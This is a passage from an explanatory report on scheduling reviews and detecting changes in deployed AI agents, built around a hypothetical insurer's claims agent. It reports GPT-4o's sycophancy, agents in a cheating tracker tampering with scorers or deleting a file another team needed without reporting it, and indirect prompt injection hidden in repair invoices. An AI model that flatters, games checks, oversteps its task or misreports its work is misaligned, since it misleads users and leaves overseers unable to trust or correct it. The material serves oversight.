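Past reviews also provide little evidence of r, the rate at which the agent develops faults. Suppose four six-monthly reviews have found nothing. The rule of three works for years as well as cases, so after two clean years r could still be as high as 1.5 a year, even if the reviews would have caught every fault. At that rate, the cheapest review interval is 2.2 months. But the same record is also consistent with one fault in twenty years, for which the cheapest interval is a year.

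The formula also assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate, but faults in the claims agent tend to follow events such as a model update or a court ruling. A rate averaged over a quiet year can be much too low for the month after an update.

The value of h may be even less certain. Unreadable letters cost the insurer some postage, while the undervalued cars cost its customers $2.4 million a year. Suppose that 99 faults in 100 each do $2 million of harm a year and the remaining one does $500 million. The average h is then about $7 million, and the cheapest interval falls from 3.8 months to two. Most of that average comes from a type of fault that the insurer has never seen, and assuming that it is five times rarer or ten times worse would change the interval.

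The square root reduces the effect of these errors, so a fourfold error in rh changes the interval only by a factor of two. But r and h can each easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If r is between 0.1 and 2 a year and h is between $200,000 and $20 million, the cheapest interval could be anywhere from 18 days to 27 months. The formula can show that a daily full review is wasteful and that a review every five years is negligent, but not that six months is right.

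Minimising average cost is also the wrong aim for harm that nobody can undo. A leak of every customer's file happens once and doesn't grow with each month that the fault goes unnoticed. It makes more sense to decide what chance of a leak is tolerable before working out the interval, as the insurer did with its filter.

### What banks did with an annual rule

Banks have used statistical models for decades, for instance to decide who gets a loan, and a faulty one can appear to work well until the economy turns down. In joint guidance known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) told banks to review each model at least once a year. They also called it good practice to fully validate every model at some fixed interval.

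The annual review could be light. Reviewers used it to decide whether a model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough, and they could simply confirm earlier work. This is a sensible way to save money, provided that reviewers sometimes decide that more work is needed.

The regulators also said banks should keep checking models when the economy is doing well, because estimates of possible losses can become too optimistic and the data may contain few examples of stress. The same argument applies to the claims agent after a spring without a flood.

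OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for smaller banks, reports that people had sometimes read "fixed interval" in the guidance as a year, whatever the risk. Even small banks with simple models had carried out full annual validations, or set up their own modelling teams, without asking whether this was reasonable. The OCC told them it didn't require annual validation and wouldn't criticise a bank solely for choosing a different, reasonable schedule.

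In April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance for all banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) drops the annual minimum. How often a model is validated now depends on factors such as its purpose, its method and how often it changes. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it won't face criticism for that alone.

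The change is good evidence that an annual rule can become an expensive routine, but weaker evidence that annual reviews were useless. The OCC's 2025 bulletin gives no count of the faulty models that such reviews had caught. It justifies the change by the burden of the reviews, and a regulator could use the same argument to remove a valuable rule.

The revised guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. Less than seven months later, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess these systems, which it calls "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on what a system could do wrong rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may need more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

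Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may adjust how often it checks a system based on the system's possible consequences, how quickly it changes, and how much it relies on models that an outside supplier continuously updates. The claims agent would rank high on all three. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and an insurer isn't a bank, so the managers who pay for the reviews would still choose the interval.

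### The ten-year review of nuclear plants

Nuclear operators run frequent surveillance tests on safety equipment such as emergency generators. NEI Magazine likens these tests to the failure-finding tasks of airline maintenance. In many countries, operators also carry out a much larger *periodic safety review*, usually every ten years, which is the longest interval EU law allows.

In the large review, the operator compares the plant with current standards, not just those used for the original approval. The comparison also draws on current knowledge, including what others have learned from accidents elsewhere, so a plant can fail the review without having changed. The operator also considers how the plant has aged and whether many small modifications, each acceptable when approved, have together weakened its safety.

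AI operators could copy this more easily than the ten-year interval. If the insurer's reviewers had to ask how they would test the agent for a first approval today, they would have a reason to look up the April ruling and the latest attacks, which they wouldn't have if they only had to rerun the January test.

The United States doesn't require the ten-year review. Its regulator instead inspects plants continuously and changes the rules for existing plants when it learns something important. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show which approach works better.

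### Six months in a fast-moving field

Most review intervals chosen by AI developers and regulators are between three and six months, which is frequent compared with reviews of banks and nuclear plants. But a reactor changes slowly, whereas DeepSeek's ten releases under one model name came roughly two months apart. A customer who tested that model every six months would have examined about one release in three, or one in six if they tested it once a year.

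Abilities can also grow a great deal between reviews. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so it triples in six months. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of more than three billion in ten years. This is not a forecast, but it shows why a review interval used in one industry is a poor guide for another.

Effective compute measures what goes into a model's training, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Even if the insurer's agent stays on the same model, the insurer's position gets worse as other models improve, because fraudsters can use the newest ones to forge invoices and search for weaknesses. An agent that could resist forgeries when it was reviewed in January may therefore be fooled by July.

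An operator could base the review interval on the rate of progress rather than on habit. If abilities grow by a factor of a each year and the operator wants them to grow by no more than a factor of g between reviews, the interval is ln g/ln a years. At the ninefold yearly pace, allowing abilities to double between reviews gives an interval of 3.8 months. This matches the cheapest interval for the claims agent only by coincidence. If the pace doubled, so that a year brought as much progress as two had before, the interval would fall to 1.9 months. This method requires a measure of progress that tracks the risk in question, which is hard to find.

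Shortening the interval also has a practical limit, because people need time to finish a review and act on it. Rausand and Lundteigen add the repair time to half the test interval when they calculate how long a fault lasts. If the insurer takes two months to analyse its results and change the agent, a quarterly review leaves each fault in place for an average of three and a half months, even if the test is perfect.

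### Faults that begin the day after

Critics of fixed schedules point out that a change made just after a review can go unexamined for the whole interval. The average delay of T/2 assumes that faults begin at random times, but people know the date of the next review. A supplier may hold back a large update until the review ends, perhaps only to avoid altering the system during a test. If most faults come from such updates, the average delay with six-monthly reviews is closer to six months than to three.

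Unpredictable dates would stop suppliers from planning around the review. If the insurer picked a random day in each half-year, the average delay before a review for faults that begin at random would rise only from 3 months to 3.5, though some intervals between reviews could last nearly a year. Random dates also would not prevent harm that is complete before any review could take place.

### Routine and cost

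The complaint that scheduled reviews turn into box-ticking is stronger. Reviewers who are allowed to confirm earlier work will often do so, particularly if they are busy and found nothing last time. Their chance of detecting a fault, s, might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 without anyone noticing, which would raise the mean detection delay from nine months to 57.

One way to estimate s is to test the reviewers. Someone at the insurer could plant ten known faults in a copy of the agent, such as an outdated policy document or a misleading note in its memory, and count how many the review team finds. If the team finds four, s is around 0.4 for faults of that sort. This estimate would probably be too high for real faults, because the tester can only plant faults that somebody has thought of. But a team that finds none clearly needs a new method.

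Cost is a good reason not to give every system the same schedule, as the small banks' experience shows, but it is a weaker reason to have no schedule at all. The insurer can check its payment limit every week for a few dollars, have a lawyer read a sample of refusals every month, and pay for a full review two or three times a year. A chatbot that suggests lunch menus to the insurer's staff might need only a yearly check.

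### A trigger that nobody has to pull

The best argument for a scheduled review is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything. A review triggered by failure requires a complaint, and one triggered by an update requires someone to know about the update. Drift triggers a review only if it shows up in something the insurer measures, and new knowledge does so only if it reaches someone who understands what it means for the agent. The review on the first of July takes place even if none of this has happened.

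A scheduled review matters most when a fault benefits the people who could report it. In their 2011 guidance, the regulators warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, and may conclude that the risk is low because the results look favourable. The agent's undervaluation of older cars saves the insurer money, so a scheduled review may be the only time anyone compares the valuations with market prices.

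A scheduled review will miss anything left off the schedule. Efficient Plant reported in 1998 that many existing industrial maintenance programmes covered fewer than a third of a plant's protective devices. Staff knew about another third but ignored it, and it wasn't unusual for nobody to know that the remaining third existed. Anthropic had a similar gap. Its bioweapon filter was off for its contractors, and its risk report overlooked the platforms they used. A harmless test message that should trip the filter, sent every month through each platform where people could reach the models, would have revealed the problem within weeks. But a test schedule based on the risk report would have left out the contractors' platforms.

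## Which changes should count as an update?

Scheduled reviews are not timed to system changes, but an update-triggered review comes just before or after one, when a new fault has done little harm and people still remember what they altered. Someone has to decide which changes count as updates, because operators and their suppliers constantly adjust prompts, tools, settings and models. Most of these changes are harmless, so operators usually re-evaluate only when a change exceeds a set threshold.

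### Small steps under a threshold

Suppose a developer must re-evaluate a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and it releases four updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.5. If the developer compares each version only with its predecessor, updates of this size never trigger a re-evaluation, however many follow. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, the fourth update triggers a re-evaluation, because it raises effective compute from about 3.4 to about 5.1 times that of the assessed version.

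If a review is due when the measure reaches g times its value in the last assessed version, and each update multiplies the measure by f, the review comes after ln g/ln f updates, rounded up. With a fourfold threshold and updates that each multiply the measure by 1.1, the fifteenth update triggers the review. Smaller increases delay the review but don't prevent it.

A test can also miss small losses because scores vary by chance. Suppose each update lowers the claims agent's accuracy by half a percentage point. The insurer tests every version on 1,000 fresh claims and rejects an update only if it scores clearly worse than the previous version. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.8 points, so the insurer can't distinguish a half-point loss from chance and accepts the update. After four updates, the agent has lost two points of accuracy and makes 400 more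 wrong decisions a month. Comparing it with the January version would probably reveal the loss, which is now more than twice the standard error.

Comparing versions in this way works only for qualities that somebody measures. It also requires testing the whole release, because changes that pass separate tests can still interact and cause failures. Other combinations of the changes don't need testing, since users don't receive them.

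### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. For each update, staff often tested many small adjustments to training separately, combined them, and then evaluated the combined model. Reinforcement learning used several *reward signals*, which are scores for the model's answers that can reflect, for instance, correctness, safety or popularity with users.

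The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. The model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

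OpenAI did review the combined model, and its scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

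OpenAI trained the model to earn good user ratings, then included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in its A/B tests of whether the training had worked. A flattering model would do well in both training and testing. The initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. For example, someone may enjoy being told that a bad business idea is brilliant and regret it only after quitting their job.

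The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the company's biggest mistake. It may have been, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they often did, stopping every release that raised doubts would have blocked many good updates too.

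The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promises to explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

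The update triggered a review, but the review had no test for the fault, so repeating the same tests would not have helped. A threshold for dangerous abilities would not have helped either, because the update mainly changed what the model tended to do.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A change to the software around a model can count as an update even if the model itself stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that the model's weights were not the cause.

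On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Many of them would have preferred better answers to faster ones, and Anthropic made high the default again on April 7.

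The next change, on March 26, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can refer back to why it edited a file or used a tool. To save time and money, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning to refer to, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored data, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

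This change had passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

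On April 16, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt, telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and, in most cases, at most 100 in its final answer. It had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding any decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

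A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model normally passes 80% of the tasks in a test, the test needs about 700 tasks for a drop of three percentage points to be twice the standard error. Anthropic doesn't report the size of its original tests. They may have been too small or covered the wrong tasks.

The overlapping changes also made one another harder to detect. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic's own use and tests didn't at first reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 of her session files, found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. Anthropic's account is consistent with her findings but doesn't confirm all of her claims. Few operators keep such detailed records. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed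 out that programmers notice poor work when they are watching, but in an automated process the damage may appear only three tasks later.

Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt with a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work will also go through a waiting period and then a gradual release. More staff will use the exact public version. Under these rules, whether a change counts as an update depends on its possible effect rather than its size, which makes sense when two sentences can measurably reduce a model's performance.

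The three changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a kit other companies use to build agents. Two insurers using the same model in the same week could therefore have had different experiences, depending on who supplied their harness.

### Hosted models that change without notice

The insurer knows when its own staff edit the agent's instructions, but it can't see whether the host has replaced the model, compressed it to save money, or added a hidden instruction.

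Repeating an ordinary benchmark is an expensive and insensitive way to find out whether a hosted model has changed. DailyBench, a project that tested five hosted models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because of the cost, about $5 a day. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) looks at *quantised* models, whose weights are stored with less precision so that they cost less to run. Their scores can be so close to the original's that an auditor who can afford only a few runs may not notice the substitution. If the provider doesn't disclose the settings it uses to generate answers, a lower score may also be due to those settings rather than a different model.

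Statistical tests can instead compare the model's answers, or the probabilities behind them, which some hosts provide. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare probabilities in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests before and after a possible change. They then repeatedly shuffle the two groups together, split them at random, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. If it rarely is, the model has probably changed.

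This works because most changes to a model slightly alter all of its answers, even those to meaningless questions. To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small models, for example by adding noise to the weights or training them on a few more conversations. The method could often detect a single additional training step.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from the answers alone, for the many hosts that don't reveal probabilities. The method sets the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero or as low as the host allows. The model then nearly always gives the same first token to a given prompt. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the host's computing decide which appears. Even a small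 change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the two answers disappears.

The method finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five prompts, then sends each prompt three more times whenever it checks the model. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

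The table compares the methods by *AUC*, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Compare the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
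| Track token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Track prompts with tied answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from the later paper, which used more models and a wider range of changes. In that paper, a temperature-zero version of the text comparison reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

Both teams also monitored real services. For more than four months, the 2025 study followed 189 endpoints (a particular model on a particular host) and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of at least one such change within six months. Rates varied widely between hosts. The 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks averaged 2.2 suspected changes each per year, while the researchers found none at OpenAI's 19. Almost all the suspected changes involved models whose weights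 are public, where customers might expect the most stability. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

The 2026 study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The host's public log confirmed one of them, showing that the host had redirected requests for a small model by the French company Mistral to a different Mistral model twice as large. At that rate, each endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, but the study chose cheap endpoints, which may change more often than others.

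An operator can't work out from the AUC alone how many alarms to expect. If the insurer checks its model every day with a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time, it will get three or four false alarms a year. If the model really changes 0.86 times a year, about four alarms in five will be false. The researchers avoided this problem in their real-world monitoring by requiring a very large shift in the probabilities or, in the later study, one that lasted at least four days. With rules this strict, they must also have missed some smaller or shorter changes.

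Only 23% of the endpoints in the 2025 study returned token probabilities, and the tied-answer method worked on about 78% of those in the 2026 study. A dishonest host could also recognise the odd prompts and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for models with public weights that is harder to evade, even if the host substitutes another model for only some requests. Any small sample can easily miss faults that affect only some requests. Fifteen replies a day would have been unlikely to reveal the 2025 routing bug in Claude while it affected under 1% of requests.

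These methods detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. Either a new type of chip or a new model can trigger them. But for a few dollars a year, the insurer can learn of many changes that its host doesn't announce, then run a short test of the agent to decide whether a longer test is needed. The insurer should also ask the host for a *pinned* version, which the host promises not to change, and for advance notice before the host withdraws it.

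### Swapping one model for another

Operators often choose to switch to a newer model because it is better or cheaper, and new models come out often. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on September 2, 2026, was the company's third Flash model in six weeks (Plumb, 2026, *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*). Google's chief executive said it was significantly better than its predecessor at agent tasks, and it outperformed many larger models on a programming test at a much lower cost.

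It also did worst in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test of how often agents cheat. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the tracker in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks on which they could cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or by doing something they shouldn't to reach their goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was supposed to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

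| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

Cheating rates differ more among Google's models than between Gemini 4 Neon and the best model from any developer. An insurer that switched from Neon to 3.8 Flash to save money would keep the same supplier and perhaps change one line of code, but would get a model that cheated almost eight times as often in these tests. A developer's reputation is a poor substitute for testing the particular model.

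The test covers only 25 scenarios, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also give agents unusual temptations, so the insurer shouldn't expect 3.8 Flash to cheat on 63% of its claims. It might cheat on almost none, or find a shortcut that applies to most of them, such as closing difficult files to reduce the average time per case.

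Models also rank differently depending on the risk. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The sentence that repair shops put in their invoices is an attack of this kind. A model that cheats less could be easier for fraudsters to fool, so the insurer needs to test the new model for both risks.

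### Plans agreed in advance

Some regulators can approve certain changes in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that keeps improving its software with new data would have to apply repeatedly. Since the end of 2022, the law has therefore let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device.

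In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, on condition that it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of scans. The company can use the plan to release the retrained program without another application only if it meets that condition. The FDA also asks companies to consider how the planned changes affect one another and what they do in combination. The trouble with GPT-4o arose from a combination of changes.

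The EU AI Act will similarly require a new assessment of a system it classes as high-risk after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for it as its provider.

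The Act does not list handling claims for damaged homes and cars as a high-risk use, but the insurer could still write such a plan for its agent.

| Change | Test before release | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for letters | A handler reads 100 letters | No wrong facts or amounts |
| New policy documents | 200 claims affected by the new terms | At least 97% correct, and no repeat of an earlier failure |
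| New version of the hosted model | Updated January test, attack attempts, and a week alongside the old version | No worse on any important type of claim than the last fully assessed version |
| Higher payment limit or a new tool | Outside the plan | Full re-evaluation |

The condition about earlier failures requires the insurer to save each one and test for it again after later changes. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, describes such a system for a digital receptionist that answers in Mandarin, Cantonese and English in the lobby of a financial institution. In a pilot with 81 answers, the receptionist's average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores differed between languages in 14 of 27 groups of equivalent questions, once by nine points. The pilot is too small to show that retesting for old failures makes the system safer,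 but it shows why a condition for release shouldn't rely only on an average.

Planning ahead helps because people set the conditions before they have spent weeks on a change and want to release it. OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give its testers' doubts when the update was already finished. But a plan can't improve the tests it relies on. If Anthropic had planned in January to release any new instruction that passed its usual evaluations, it would still have released the one that limited the model's answers to 100 words.

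### How much to test

The argument for repeating every test after every change is that nobody can reliably predict which changes matter. OpenAI thought its April update was subtle, and Anthropic thought its brevity instruction was harmless. People who worked on a change also have a reason to call it minor, because that lets them release it sooner.

The cost can be prohibitive, though. If the insurer edits its agent once a week and pays $50,000 for a full review each time, it will spend $2.6 million a year, more than the assumed $2 million annual cost of a typical undetected fault. Its reviewers would also have little time to develop new tests, a problem Anthropic had even with a quarterly schedule.

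A rough calculation shows which updates justify a full review. With a scheduled review every 3.8 months, the next one is on average 1.9 months away, and by then a new fault would do about $317,000 of harm. If a full review costs $50,000 and finds every fault, it is worth its cost when the chance that the update has introduced one exceeds 50/317, or about 16%. If a quick test costs $1,000 and finds half of all faults, it is worth its cost when that chance exceeds about 0.6%. The insurer might put the chance at 30% for a new model and 1% for a new sentence in the instructions, which would justify a full review of the model and a quick test of the sentence.

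Small risks also add up between reviews. If each edit has a 1% chance of introducing a fault and the quick test finds half of them, 32 edits leave roughly a 16% chance of an undetected fault. An insurer that makes three edits a week would reach that point in under eleven weeks. If the next scheduled review were still two months away, it would be worth bringing forward. The same reasoning applies when comparing a version's computing power with that of the last fully assessed version.

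All of these percentages are guesses, and the insurer is likely to guess too low for changes that look small. The number of edited words is a poor guide to the risk. Someone other than the author of the change should assess whether it could cause the agent to gain a new power, see different information, lose information it used to have, or have less time to reason. Because nobody can undo a leak of customers' files, the insurer should test the filter that prevents such leaks after any change that could disable it, regardless of the calculation.

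Making several changes at once saves money because the insurer can test them together, but it makes a fault harder to trace. Anthropic had to separate the effects of three changes before it could explain its users' complaints. The insurer could release changes monthly and test the complete release, while keeping each change easy to switch off. If a problem appears, engineers can remove the changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt.

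For a new model, it can also run the old and new versions on the same claims for a week, with the new one's payment tool disabled, and compare their decisions. If the versions disagree on 150 of the week's roughly 5,000 claims, a handler who spends ten minutes on each disagreement could check them all in 25 hours. About ten would be the duplicate claims that the new version would pay without searching for earlier payments, and an experienced handler would probably see the pattern by the third or fourth. The test works only if the host keeps the old version available for that week. It also reveals only differences, so if both versions undervalue older cars, the handler won't see those claims.

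## Can drift detection find the changes that matter?

People can compare an old version with a new one only if they know there is a new one. A drift-triggered review doesn't depend on this, because it starts when a measurement, such as the share of claims the agent refuses, moves too far from its normal value. It can therefore reveal unannounced changes, including changes outside the system. But the insurer mainly wants to know whether the agent's decisions are still right, which is usually the hardest thing to measure.

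### Three kinds of drift

*DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, names the usual types of drift, which researchers call covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

- *Input drift* (covariate shift) is a change in the cases that arrive. After a hailstorm, the agent sees more damaged cars, but the right decision about any particular car stays the same.
- A *change in outcome shares* (label shift) is a change in how often each answer is the right one. If fraud becomes more common, the share of claims that deserve a refusal might rise from 10% to 13%.
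- *Concept drift* is a change in the right answer for the same input. The April court ruling on water damage turned correct refusals into wrong ones.

An agent can cope with input drift if it handles hail damage as well as it handles burst pipes. Concept drift is more dangerous because the claim files can look exactly as they did before. The law changed between March and May, but the agent received the same kinds of water-damage claims in both months and refused the same ones.

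### The population stability index

Banks have long used the *population stability index* to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose data was used to build a credit model. The analyst divides the cases into bins and compares each bin's share in a reference period, e, with its current share, a. The index is the sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e). Each term is positive or zero, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

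| Size of claim | January share (e) | July share (a) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 50% | 35% | 0.05 |
| $500 to $2,000 | 30% | 35% | 0.01 |
| Above $2,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.04 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and a value above 0.25 means a great deal has. July's value is about 0.1. The agent may be just as accurate on large claims as on small ones, but handlers have to approve every payment above $2,000, and they now have 6,000 claims a month to check, up from 4,000. The insurer therefore has good reason to look at how carefully the handlers are checking.

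Suppose the July shares had been the same as in January. The index would be zero, even though the court ruling meant the agent was now wrong to refuse 60 of the claims it refused each month. An index of the agent's decisions would also be zero, because the agent was still refusing the claims it would have refused in January.

The usual thresholds also don't depend on sample size. With three bins and only 40 claims in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.1. With 20,000 claims in each period, chance produces an average of about 0.0002, so an index far below 0.1 may still reflect a real shift.

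### Detectors that keep a running score

An insurer that compares whole months has to wait until the month ends. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates after every case.

Suppose the insurer's staff check a random sample of the agent's decisions. They normally find that 1% are wrong, and they want to know if the rate rises to 2%. They start with a score of zero, add 68 points for each wrong decision and subtract one point for each right one. The score never falls below zero, and they raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

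The 68 comes from comparing error rates of 1% and 2%. A wrong decision is twice as likely at the higher rate, while a right decision is only about 1% less likely, so one wrong decision is as much evidence for the higher rate as 68 right ones are for the lower rate (ln 2 divided by ln(0.99/0.98)). At a 1% error rate, 100 decisions add 68 points on average and subtract 99, so the score tends to return to zero. At 2%, they add 136 and subtract 98, so it tends to rise. The score is kept from going below zero because a long good period could otherwise push it so low that a later alarm would be delayed.

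| Alarm threshold | Average checks between false alarms | Average checks to detect a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 2,000 (10 months) | 360 (under 2 months) |
| 300 points | 7,100 (3 years) | 600 (3 months) |
| 400 points | 21,700 (9 years) | 850 (4 months) |

The times assume that staff check 200 decisions a month and that errors are independent. Raising the threshold from 200 to 400 makes false alarms about ten times rarer but more than doubles the delay. The insurer also needs to know the normal error rate for the chart to work. If the true rate in January was 1.5%, the score would keep reaching the threshold even though nothing had changed.

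*ADWIN* (adaptive windowing) doesn't need a normal rate. It keeps a window of recent cases and splits it at many points into an older and a newer part. For each split, it compares the two averages, allowing larger differences when one part is small. If a difference is too large to plausibly be chance, ADWIN reports drift and discards the older part.

Suppose the window holds 60,000 decisions, and the agent refused 10% of the oldest 40,000 claims and 13% of the newest 20,000. ADWIN would report drift and drop the older 40,000. After that, it would compare new decisions with a 13% refusal rate. Dropping old data is useful for software that must adapt to new conditions, but if nobody investigates the alarm, a fault can become part of the reference. The insurer should therefore also keep the January figures.

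### How many decisions staff must check

The agent's log doesn't show which refusals were right, so staff have to check decisions by hand. Suppose the insurer wants to compare the error rate before and after a possible change. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂. The number of checked cases it needs in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

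For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 2,300. If staff check 200 cases a month, collecting that many after the change takes nearly a year, and the agent will have made roughly 2,300 extra wrong decisions by then. The CUSUM chart is faster partly because checking can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and partly because the old error rate is treated as known.

Smaller changes are much harder to find. The 40 duplicate payments raise the agent's error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. If the rate was 1% before, the insurer would need about 43,000 checked cases in each period to detect the rise. Checking that many would take 18 years at 200 a month.

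### Too many alarms

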